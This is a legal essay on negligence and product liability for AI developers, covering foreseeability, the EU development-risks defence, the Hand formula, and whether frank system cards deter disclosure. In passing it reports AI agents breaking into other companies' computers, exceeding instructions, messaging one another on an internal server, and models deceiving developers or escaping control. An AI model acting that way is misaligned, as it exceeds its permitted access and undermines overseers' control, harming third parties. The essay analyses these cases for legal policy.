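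That answer is weaker than the rest of his argument. No one knows how to build a decision tree that can do the work of a leading language model, so the developer's real alternative may be to offer a much less useful product or none at all. Whether it should have done so is a question about reasonable care, and the argument about foreseeability does not depend on the answer. A company that connects an agent to other people's computers, knowing it cannot predict what the agent will do, has notice of a broad range of possible accidents.

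Abungu's proposal is narrower than this reasoning might suggest. It covers only personal injury claims against the developers of agents that carry out many steps with little or no supervision. It mainly concerns the duty of care. Oregon courts in effect presume that harm is foreseeable when they decide whether a duty exists, and he would not change their approach. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also start from a duty but may reject it on policy grounds, which he would allow only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security. New York courts examine the particular facts closely before they recognise a duty. He would have them treat any personal injury as foreseeable if it results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent.

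Abungu gives the example of a hospital that uses an agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before a jury heard the case. Under the proposed rule, the claim would go to a jury, which would decide whether the developer had been careful. Abungu would leave the rules on breach and proximate cause unchanged because he thinks juries can judge both fairly on the facts.

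The cold-storage company could not use this rule because its only loss was property. The rule also depends little on published warnings, since a developer would owe the duty because of what it had built, even if nobody had warned about AI agents. Warnings would matter only when the jury considered whether the developer had taken enough care and whether the injury was of a foreseeable kind.

### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

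Under a 1985 European Union directive, someone injured by a defective product must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Under the "development risks" defence in Article 7(e), the producer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time it put the product into circulation, would not have enabled anyone to discover the defect.

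The leading interpretation comes from *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), a case the European Commission lost in the European Court of Justice. British legislation defined the defence by what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the Commission complained that this turned strict liability back into negligence. The court dismissed the complaint because no British court had yet applied the wording in a way that conflicted with the directive, and the legislation required courts to follow the directive.

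The European Court of Justice nevertheless explained the defence in terms unfavourable to producers. The test is the objective state of knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", and not the industry's usual practice or what the producer actually knew. The law presumes that the producer was informed of that knowledge. The only concession is that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation, and the court left national courts to work out what accessible means.

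Most system cards and incident reports are free to read online, so an AI developer would struggle to argue that they were inaccessible. It would have a much better case if the only evidence of a defect was in a rival's unpublished test results. The burden of proof also matters. Borel's widow had to persuade a jury that the manufacturers should have known about asbestosis, whereas a European producer has to prove that the defect could not have been discovered.

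An English case from 2001 comes even closer to the problem of unpredictable AI. In that case, 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions and blood products sued the blood authorities, according to legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*, which reprints part of the judgment. The authorities knew that some blood carried the virus. They argued that the defence should protect a producer with no accessible means of discovering the defect in a particular product, as reported in All England Law Reports' *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that Mr Justice Burton rejected this argument because the risk was known, and it was irrelevant that nobody could detect it in individual products. A producer who knows or should know of a defect "continues to produce at his own risk", in the words of Litigation Letter, a British legal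 newsletter.

AI developers are in a similar position when they know that a model occasionally exceeds its instructions but cannot tell which task will trigger the behaviour. On Burton's reasoning, the defence would not protect them just because they could not predict the individual case. The comparison is imperfect because only some of the blood was infected, while every copy of a model is the same. A claimant would have to show that the model as designed was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

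A published warning might even help the developer on that issue. Courts consider how the producer presented the product, and the British legislation mentions warnings. The developer could argue that anyone who had read its system card would have expected occasional misbehaviour. This argument is much weaker against someone who never used the model or saw the card. The directive also prevents producers from using contract terms to exclude their liability to injured people.

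A new directive, 2024/2853, applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software and keeps a form of the development risks defence, so the 1997 ruling is likely to remain relevant to new AI models. The cold-storage company could not recover the value of its spoiled stock under either directive, because both mainly protect individuals, not commercial property. A patient injured directly by an AI system would be in a better position.

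### Duty, breach and the limits of foreseeability

In negligence, published warnings help prove more than a duty of care, but they don't establish breach on their own, because they are better evidence of a risk than of the burden of reducing it. In Borel's case, the manufacturers could have taken the obvious and cheap precaution of telling workers that the dust might kill them. The Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos insulation might be useful enough to sell despite the danger, but the companies still had to give an adequate warning.

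A developer that knows its agents sometimes break into computers has no equally simple remedy. It could restrict their access to the internet, monitor them more closely or delay the release, and each option has different drawbacks. On Choi's account of the standard of care, a court would also not expect the developer to adopt safeguards that are still experimental.

The verdict in Borel's case shows that a jury may accept that a danger was foreseeable without blaming everyone who should have foreseen it. The jurors found four of the six manufacturers negligent and cleared Pittsburgh Corning and Armstrong Cork. They found none of the six grossly negligent, and they found that Borel himself had been negligent. His widow won on strict liability, for which the jury held all six companies responsible and set damages at $79,436.24. It is unwise to read too much into the split, which the Fifth Circuit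 found "puzzling" because both claims against the two cleared companies rested on the same failure to warn. The court let the verdict stand because juries need not be consistent.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument may make almost every harm from AI foreseeable. People have published warnings about AI and fraud, hacking, manipulation, weapons, accidents and human extinction. Abungu's own categories of misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly every way an agent could injure someone. If a court presumed that a developer knew of all these warnings and described the harm broadly, foreseeability would no longer distinguish a developer that ignored a clear danger from one that had a freak accident.

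Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating make a related objection to removing foreseeability from the duty of care. They think it unreasonably burdensome to hold people responsible for injuries they could not foresee, and doubt that doing so would make anyone more careful, because nobody can take precautions against unknown risks. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at later stages of a case. He also thinks that easier access to court is valuable to injured people even where it does not prevent accidents, and might push developers towards more transparent designs.

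His reply is convincing only if the later stages remain demanding. Weil wants a broad view of foreseeability at the proximate cause stage, while Abungu wants one at the duty stage and would leave proximate cause as it is. A court that followed both would relax the test at both stages, and would then have to rely almost entirely on breach to separate careless developers from unlucky ones.

Even the expert-knowledge rule leaves some room for genuine surprise. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), an electrician who had worked near asbestos insulation at a California naval shipyard sued the insulation's manufacturers for failing to warn him. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could defend itself with "state-of-the-art" evidence, meaning evidence of what anyone could have known at the time, according to Casebriefs' *Anderson v Owens Corning Fiberglass Corp*,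 a summary for law students. An AI developer could use such evidence to show that neither the available research nor a reasonable programme of testing would have revealed the danger.

The plea of surprise should work best for the first company to encounter a new type of behaviour. When OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes on an internal server in May 2026, the company could plausibly have said that it had never seen anything like it. A developer whose agents did the same in December could not, because OpenAI had by then published an account of what happened. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, had come out more than a year before the May incident, so a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI should have been looking for trouble between agents, even if nobody had predicted a message board.

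## The view that a known risk is not yet a fault

A developer that admits it foresaw the harm still has a good defence, which is that it was reasonable to run the risk. Airlines know that planes occasionally crash, and surgeons know that some of their patients will die, but it is not negligent to fly planes or operate on people. In the cold-storage case, the system card proves what the developer knew, but the storage company would still have to prove breach.

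### Small risks and cheap precautions

The classic authority for this defence is the House of Lords' decision in *Bolton v Stone* (1951). In August 1947 a cricket ball hit Bessie Stone outside her house in Manchester. It had travelled nearly 100 yards and cleared a fence whose top was about 17 feet above the pitch. The club had played there since about 1864, and according to the evidence only about six balls had reached the road in 38 years. Stone argued that even one would have been enough to warn the club of the danger.

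Lord Reid accepted that an accident of this kind was readily foreseeable, but he and the other four judges found for the club. He reasoned that if foreseeability were the whole test, it would not matter whether the ball landed in a busy street or a quiet country lane. In his view, a careful person tries not to create a "substantial" risk. Lord Oaksey thought life would be almost impossible for anyone who took precautions against every foreseeable risk. Lord Radcliffe saw nothing unfair in making the club compensate Stone, but said that negligence law was concerned "less with what is fair than with what is culpable".

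*Bolton* helps AI developers less than it first appears to. Lord Reid considered the case "not far from the borderline" and would have found against the club if the risk had been more than extremely small. Almost nothing had gone wrong in decades of cricket at the ground, whereas METR has already catalogued dozens of incidents in the much shorter history of AI agents.

A defendant also needs some reason for running even a very small risk. The Privy Council established this in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound) (No 2)* (1966), which arose from the same fire in Sydney Harbour as the first *Wagon Mound* case. The plaintiffs in the second case owned two ships under repair at the wharf, according to LexPlug's summary for law students, *Overseas Tankship Ltd. v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound 2)*. On different evidence from the first case, the Privy Council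 found that the risk of fire had been real, though remote, and held the defendants liable.

Lord Reid explained that a reasonable person would neglect such a risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. The ship's engineer had no such reason. Discharging the oil was an offence and wasted money, so it was in his interest to stop it at once. To remove its risk, the cricket club would have had to give up playing on its ground.

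Some precautions against AI agents are probably easy to take, like stopping the oil discharge in Wagon Mound (No 2), and don't require a sacrifice as large as giving up cricket in Bolton v Stone. One is to limit agents' access to shared logins, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. A developer that knew of that incident and still gave its agents logins they did not need could hardly defend itself by saying that break-ins were rare.

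### Judging by the knowledge of the day

The law does not require even a very cheap precaution if nobody could be expected to know of the danger. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a Court of Appeal case, two men were paralysed from the waist down after being given spinal anaesthetics for minor operations on the same day in 1947. The hospital kept the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol would be very dangerous if it got into an ampoule, so he checked each one for cracks, but the phenol had seeped in through cracks too fine to see.

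A strong dye in the phenol would have revealed the leak, and some other hospitals used one. Lord Justice Somervell observed that Graham could have arranged this precaution with no more than a sentence to a nurse. The court nevertheless held that he had not been negligent, because competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not generally know about invisible cracks. The first British warning to the profession appeared in a textbook in 1951. Lord Justice Denning said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." Hindsight bias makes this difficult to avoid.

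Denning added that if hospitals continued to store ampoules in the same way after the textbook's warning, they could not complain if a court found them negligent. A published account of an AI incident, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face intrusion, could similarly deprive other developers of this defence.

*Roe* is also more favourable to defendants than the Fifth Circuit's asbestos ruling. American publications had mentioned colouring the disinfectant, but the Court of Appeal did not expect an anaesthetist in Derbyshire to know that. The Fifth Circuit would have expected a manufacturer to keep up with the research. A leading AI developer, with its own research staff and testing programme, is more like the manufacturer.

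### Working through the Hand formula

When a defendant does know of a risk, the Hand formula offers a way to decide how much it should spend on reducing it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, supplies some convenient figures. An imaginary developer faces a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $200 billion. It can choose one of three safety regimes:

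- a basic one for $10 million, which cuts the probability to 1%;
- an advanced one for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5%;
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1%.

With no safety regime, the expected loss (P × L) is 2% of $200 billion, or $4 billion. The basic regime reduces it to $2 billion, the advanced regime to $1 billion and the comprehensive regime to $200 million.

Applying the formula properly means comparing the extra cost of each step with the extra loss it prevents. The basic regime costs $10 million and prevents an expected loss of $2 billion. Moving from basic to advanced costs another $40 million and prevents a further $1 billion. Moving from advanced to comprehensive costs another $150 million and prevents a further $800 million, more than five times the cost. A developer that stopped at the advanced regime would therefore be in breach, even though it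 had already removed three-quarters of the risk.

The defence's case is strongest when a developer has paid for the comprehensive regime and no further precaution is worth taking. The developer would not be in breach, even though it would know that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200 billion catastrophe remained. If the catastrophe happened, the victims could prove that the developer had foreseen it and still lose their negligence claim.

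However, the calculation depends on knowing the probability. Suppose that each regime removes the same proportion of the risk as before, but that the initial risk might be 2%, 0.1% or 0.001%. The results are very different:

| Step | Extra cost | Expected loss prevented at 2% | At 0.1% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regime to basic | $10 million | $2 billion | $100 million | $1 million |
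| Basic to advanced | $40 million | $1 billion | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Advanced to comprehensive | $150 million | $800 million | $40 million | $0.4 million |

If the initial risk is 0.1%, the developer should stop at the advanced regime. If it is 0.001%, even the basic regime costs ten times as much as the loss it prevents. The basic regime is worth buying only if the initial risk is above 0.01%, and the comprehensive one only if it is above 0.375%. A warning that a catastrophe "could" happen is compatible with every risk level in the table, so it doesn't show which precautions the developer should have taken.

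Uncertainty can also count against the developer. Suppose the developer sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 2% and otherwise expects it to be negligible. The average is then about 0.4%, just enough to justify the comprehensive regime. With so much at stake, it would also be worth spending a good deal on tests that narrowed the range. But a plaintiff can make almost any precaution look worthwhile by multiplying an enormous loss by a guessed probability. A jury would have to decide whether any evidence supported the number.

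### How a warning can protect the company that wrote it

Manufacturers often have a duty to warn customers about the dangers of a useful product, and a clear warning can satisfy that duty. Suppose the system card had stated that the model sometimes breaks into other computers when it can't finish a task, and had advised customers to restrict the model's internet access. A customer that ignored this advice and lost its own files could not easily claim that it had received no warning.

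Responsibility may also shift to a customer that misuses or alters the model. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that supplies a model to a university, which carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed as a result, the university may be liable. The developer probably should not be, unless it had reason to expect such carelessness.

A warning can also help to show that the user already knew of the danger. American cigarette makers long argued that they had no duty to warn smokers about risks that were "common knowledge". In *American Tobacco Co. v. Grinnell* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court accepted this defence for the general health risks of smoking, which it thought the public already knew about in 1952, when the smoker started smoking. It did not accept the defence for addiction, because the company had not proved that ordinary people knew smoking was addictive.

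AI developers would face the same distinction between general and specific knowledge. Most people who use chatbots know that chatbots make mistakes. But a business owner could read many headlines about human extinction without learning that an AI agent doing the business's paperwork might break into another company's network.

English law has a version of this argument for obvious dangers. In *Lewis v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2020), a cricket ball hit Phoebe Lewis in the eye as she walked beside a pitch in Battersea Park. She said it had never occurred to her that a public park would allow a real, hard cricket ball. The trial judge awarded her £16,911.84, mainly because the council had not warned her about the game, but the High Court allowed the council's appeal.

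According to the law firm Fielding Porter's *duty to warn analysed in context of cricket ball accident*, the council had no duty to tell a woman injured by a cricket ball in a public park that a match was in progress, because 13 cricketers were in full view. Goudie (2020), in *Liability for Accident in Public Park*, notes that, as in *Bolton*, the accident being foreseeable was not enough to establish liability.

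Knowledge of a danger matters in these cases because the person who has it can act on it. Someone can decide not to start smoking, and Lewis could have kept an eye on the game. Bystanders often have less choice. Someone who breathes other people's smoke at work may know that it is harmful, but did not choose the risk and may not be able to avoid it. The cold-storage company did not choose its risk either.

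The developer might reply that every company with an internet connection knows about hackers and should protect itself. If the storage company had neglected basic security, a court might reduce its damages. But the storage company's carelessness would not prove that the developer had taken reasonable care.

### Whether releasing a model can itself be careless

The argument so far has assumed that developers can make their models safer by spending more, but some failures may have no known remedy. Ramakrishnan quotes a 2026 manuscript in which Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with such failures. In Weil's view, courts examine whether a defendant took adequate precautions while carrying on an activity, not whether it should have carried on the activity at all. If current science can neither predict nor prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, the plaintiff cannot identify a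 reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

Weil prefers strict liability, under which the developer would pay for the harm however careful it had been. Hawthorne similarly argues in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk AI agents pose to third parties, AI companies and their customers must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

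Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely question how much of an activity people do. A truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store for the scenery exposes more pedestrians to danger for very little benefit, yet few judges would let a jury hold the driver liable for this. Ramakrishnan attributes this partly to social norms, which permit the ordinary risks of driving. No comparable norm allows a company to release a potentially dangerous AI system on the grounds that its behaviour is hard to predict.

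He also thinks such a release is more naturally described as a lack of care than as too much of an activity. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company's duty of care ranges from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to taking the drug off the market. Lord Reid had also treated stopping as a precaution in *Bolton*, when he said that if cricket on a certain ground created a substantial risk, it "should not be played there at all".

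Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that released a model knowing that it could not control a serious danger. Arguing that the danger could not be controlled might even invite punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had responded to a claim over misaligned behaviour by arguing that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In its answer in the *Raine* case, for example, OpenAI relies on its testing and safeguards. This offers some support for his view, but there have been few such cases, and a developer's lawyers would naturally prefer to say that it had been careful.

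Ramakrishnan is right that the law allows a claim based on the release itself, but winning one could be very difficult. The *Lance* court was discussing drugs that are too harmful for anyone to use, and hardly anyone could say that of a leading AI model with millions of satisfied users. It would usually be easier to argue that the developer released the model too early or to too many people.

Developers can limit a release. Anthropic gave one powerful model to selected organisations, including some responsible for critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. OpenAI gives verified users access to its models for higher-risk cybersecurity work. These arrangements can give defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools.

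Two decisions in 2026 show that developers can also withhold a model or postpone building one. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

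After these decisions, a developer with similar test results could not plausibly claim that it had no choice but to proceed. But proceeding would not necessarily be negligent, because a company that waits may be doing more than the law requires. The benefits of waiting can also be hard to measure. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but that estimate does not include the value of the safety work Anthropic meant to do in that time.

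The burden of withholding a model includes the public's lost benefits as well as the developer's lost revenue. This is Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence to strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer bears all the costs of harm but can't collect payment for all the good its model does. It might stop a model from giving useful medical information because a few people would use it to harm themselves. Weil would use subsidies to reward the wider benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not remove the incentive to disable particular useful functions, and that a subsidy precise enough to do so would be very hard to administer.

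Ramakrishnan devised the $200 billion example to illustrate another argument for negligence. The imaginary developer has only $5 billion in assets, so it cannot lose more than that, however large the damages. Under strict liability, moving from the basic to the advanced regime would cost it $40 million but reduce its own expected loss by only $25 million. Under negligence, better precautions might let it avoid liability altogether, and Ramakrishnan thinks this would give it a significant incentive to choose either of the two stronger regimes.

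His figures support this for the advanced regime, if a court would accept that regime as reasonable care, but not for the comprehensive one. With no precautions, the developer's expected loss is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend $200 million on the comprehensive regime, even if that guaranteed victory in every lawsuit.

Ramakrishnan would also make breach easier to prove. If a model does something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, he would let the jury find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. The break-in at the cold-storage company would probably qualify. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care and that the remaining risk was worth running, but relying on the storage company's lack of evidence would be unwise. Under a stronger version of the rule, the developer would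 lose unless it proved that it had been careful.

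## The view that using warnings against their authors will silence them

If courts treat a frank system card as proof that its author foresaw the harm, the next developer may decide not to write one. This objection is about future warnings, so it applies even when the developer deserves to lose the current case. A column in Axios calls candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation" and says companies' lawyers will push for blander documents. That is only a prediction, but legal scholars described the same incentive in the chemical industry decades ago.

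### How a safety record can make losing more expensive

Testing creates a record of what the developer knew, and proof of that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Suppose, with invented figures, that an untested model has a 10% chance of spoiling $10 million of vaccines. The storage company has little evidence of what the developer knew, so it has only a 30% chance of winning its lawsuit. The developer's expected liability is 10% × 30% × $10 million, or $300,000.

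Now suppose testing reveals the problem and lets the developer cut the chance of an accident to 4%. The test reports also double the storage company's chance of winning, to 60%, and lead the jury to add $20 million in punitive damages. The expected bill becomes 4% × 60% × $30 million, or $720,000. The developer has cut the chance of an accident by more than half, but its expected bill has more than doubled, not counting the cost of the tests.

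The punitive damages account for the whole increase. Without them, the bill after testing would be $240,000, slightly less than the bill without testing. But punitive damages should mainly threaten a company that finds a problem and leaves it alone, not one that has cut the risk by more than half. Still, no one knows before testing whether the remedy will be cheap, so a company that fears an expensive one may choose not to test.

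Ramakrishnan thinks that market pressure already discourages companies from looking for bad news about their products, and that the prospect of lawsuits discourages them further. A careful record may help a company prove that it took reasonable care, but it also "creates attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys", who can use it to prove causation as well as knowledge. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face regulators that can demand tests or recalls. He sees no comparable regime for AI, although California and New York now require some disclosure.

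Ramakrishnan is especially worried because so much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies. Outsiders depend on the companies to discover what their models might do, and some of the gravest risks, such as loss of control, are still poorly understood. He thinks it would be unwise to expect AI developers to be much more altruistic than other manufacturers of dangerous products, though he does not assume they care only about money.

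### What chemical manufacturers chose not to learn

Wagner (1997) gives the classic account of this problem in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*. At the time, more than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research available. Wagner blamed this partly on American courts, which in her view gave manufacturers "immunity for ignorance" and imposed a "penalty for knowledge".

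The immunity came from the rules on causation. Cancer may appear decades after exposure to a chemical and can have many other causes, so a plaintiff needs scientific studies showing that the chemical can cause the disease. The manufacturer is best placed to do those studies, because it knows the product's composition and may keep it secret. If it does no research, probably nobody else will. Government laboratories had tested only 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated for cancer studies on animals, and each study took about six to eight years.

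Good research did not reliably protect companies either. Some states allowed a state-of-the-art defence like the one in *Anderson*, but others did not, and plaintiffs could often choose where to sue. If a jury found a company's testing slightly below the standard, the company lost the defence and its own results were used against it. Wagner (2004) later extended the argument to regulation. A company that documents the harm it causes may face more rules, so when the stakes are high it has reason both to avoid producing evidence and to attack public research.

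Wagner's argument fits some AI harms much better than others. She limits it to injuries that take a long time to appear, because immediate ones are easier to prove. When an agent breaks into a warehouse's network, the refrigeration fails at once, and the warehouse may have its own logs of the intrusion. The chemical comparison is closer when someone blames a chatbot for a gradual decline in mental health. In the *Raine* case, brought after a teenager's suicide, OpenAI alleges in its answer that he was already mentally ill.

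Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability is at best a partial solution. Plaintiffs would not need to prove what the developer knew, so a frank document would seem less dangerous. But evidence of fault would still expose the developer to punitive damages and would probably increase what juries award for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both kinds of damages, but he thinks that would weaken the incentive to be careful.

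Strict liability could also make companies more reluctant to collect evidence about causation, because causation would be most of what a plaintiff still had to prove. Ramakrishnan considers a developer that can either publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers and log what customers do. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and once they are published, anyone with suitable computers can use them. If a criminal uses the downloaded model in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to show which model was used, so the developer is less likely to be held liable if it publishes the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release.

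That temptation exists under negligence too, but there a jury might decide that publishing the weights was itself careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate. Under strict liability, the developer has no such reason. Ramakrishnan concedes that negligence is worse in another respect. It makes the developer's knowledge part of the case against the developer.

### Testing as a defence, and ignorance as a fault

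A company's lawyers may recommend more testing for purely selfish reasons. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence law, a general counsel can tell the company's leaders that following the best testing practices will give them some protection from a ruinous judgment. OpenAI uses its testing this way in its answer in *Raine*, asserting that GPT-4o, the model involved, passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and citing its published safety scorecard.

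The plaintiffs complain that OpenAI tested too little. They allege that it moved the launch up to beat a Google release by one day and "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week". This complaint would have been easier to make against a developer that had done no evaluation. In the invented example, if the test reports reduced the storage company's chance of winning to 20% and ruled out punitive damages, the expected bill would fall from $300,000 to $80,000. Whether silence saves a company money therefore depends largely on how juries react to an honest record.

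Courts can also treat ignorance as a breach of duty. The Fifth Circuit required asbestos manufacturers to test their products, and other courts have relaxed the rules of proof when a defendant's failings left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody could say exactly how. The hotel had ignored repeated notices from the county inspector, and the California Supreme Court required it to prove that its failings had not caused the deaths.

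Wagner describes a 1988 Missouri case, *Elam v. Alcolac*, in which a chemical plant had failed to record its toxic releases. The people who sued could not prove how much of any chemical they had breathed in. The appeals court ruled for them anyway, because the plant's conduct had made that proof impossible.

These cases weaken the argument that companies benefit from ignorance, but they don't refute it. The hotel and the chemical plant had flagrantly broken safety rules, and judges may be less generous to the victims of a company that never commissioned a study. An AI developer that switched off its logs would resemble Alcolac, but one that had not thought to test whether its agents would leave one another messages would have a better excuse. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes going further than existing law by treating the failure to test chemicals as a public nuisance in itself, so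 that a court could order tests without waiting for a physical injury.

### What happened when hospitals admitted mistakes

Medicine offers some evidence on whether candour leads to more lawsuits. Before 2001, the University of Michigan Health System typically passed malpractice claims to its defence lawyers. In July 2001 it began investigating them itself, admitting fault and offering compensation whenever it found a medical error. If it found none, it explained its reasons and defended the claim vigorously. By February 2003 it had integrated this programme with its patient safety work.

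In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. After the program began, the monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The rate of claims that never became lawsuits also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000, and the typical time to resolve a claim fell from 16 months to just under a year.

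The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the programme may not have caused the improvement. The hospital system was also unusual because it had its own insurance company and generally settled in its own name, so it rarely had to report individual doctors to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register of malpractice payments. Kachalia and colleagues cautiously conclude that a hospital can disclose its errors and offer compensation without increasing its liability.

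Apology laws, which stop plaintiffs from using a doctor's apology as evidence, have had less encouraging results. Legislators in 39 states and the District of Columbia passed them hoping that patients who received an apology would be less likely to sue. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) tested this with data from a large malpractice insurer. According to *Apology Not Accepted* (Commins, 2019), the data covered 90% of the providers in a single specialty that included both surgeons and non-surgeons.

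The apology laws made no real difference for surgeons, but for non-surgeons they increased both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment. McMichael and colleagues think this is consistent with asymmetric information, where the doctor knows something the patient does not. A patient may first learn of a doctor's mistake from the apology. Van Horn gave Claims Journal (2019) the simpler explanation that "people sue for money".

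Ho and Liu reached a different result. They found that malpractice payments were 13%, or $32,342, lower in states with apology laws, according to the review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*. Their data came from the National Practitioner Data Bank, which covers only cases in which somebody paid compensation, so it could not show whether the laws led more patients to sue. The insurer's data could show this, but only for one specialty.

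Michigan offered money along with its admissions, while the apology laws only protected the apology itself, which may explain why the results differ. A system card is closer to an apology than to the Michigan programme because it offers no compensation. Unlike either, it comes before the harm and addresses the whole public. The medical studies examine whether candour or its legal protection affects lawsuits, so they do not show how far the fear of lawsuits keeps doctors or AI developers quiet.

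### Whether AI developers have become less open

One measure of AI developers' openness did fall. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gave developers an average score of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The index covers risk along with other subjects, such as training data. Its compilers also added questions and companies in 2025, so the two averages are not strictly comparable.

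Reports of incidents increased in 2026. OpenAI disclosed ten in September and October alone under its new framework. The increase could reflect more openness, more incidents, or both. It does not show whether fear of lawsuits affected what companies published.

### Making disclosure compulsory

A developer cannot save money by staying silent if the law requires it to disclose risks. California adopted this approach in September 2025 with SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

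The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed essentially without supervision, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A developer that reports such a risk comes close to conceding that the harm was foreseeable, because the definition uses that word. The report would not settle a negligence case, because a court would apply its own test, but the plaintiff's lawyers would certainly quote it.

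The developer also cannot safely play the risk down. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Securities law puts similar pressure on companies that sell shares, as Anthropic's S-1 illustrates.

The California law still lets developers stay silent about some risks. It requires summaries and lets developers remove trade secrets and security details, though they must keep the full text for five years. A model counts as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside the rules. Damage to one warehouse of vaccines would be far below the law's thresholds for harm.

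Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Most of the definition requires an injury, a death or an actual catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The intrusion into Hugging Face may not qualify, even though OpenAI's account of it is among the most useful warnings any developer has published.

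New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. An Illinois bill, SB 315, mirrors both laws, according to the Daily Herald. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI companies relies more on confidential reporting. Companies that accept its safety chapter send the EU's AI Office detailed risk reports on their most powerful models and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce the risks.

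Confidential reports give a regulator information without giving it directly to plaintiffs. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but that does not bar their use in court. However, a confidential report does not warn other developers. In *Roe*, Lord Justice Denning thought hospitals could no longer plead ignorance of invisible cracks after a textbook had described them, but a letter to a ministry would not have had the same effect.

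The federal government has relied on promises made by six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An outside auditor makes it harder for a company to avoid creating a record. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that came to fear its auditor's findings could withdraw.

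### Keeping warnings out of evidence

Lawmakers could instead let developers write freely and restrict what plaintiffs may show a jury. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence already restricts evidence of repairs in this way. If a defendant takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use that measure to prove negligence or a defect. Otherwise a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would be taken as an admission of fault. The plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies that it was.

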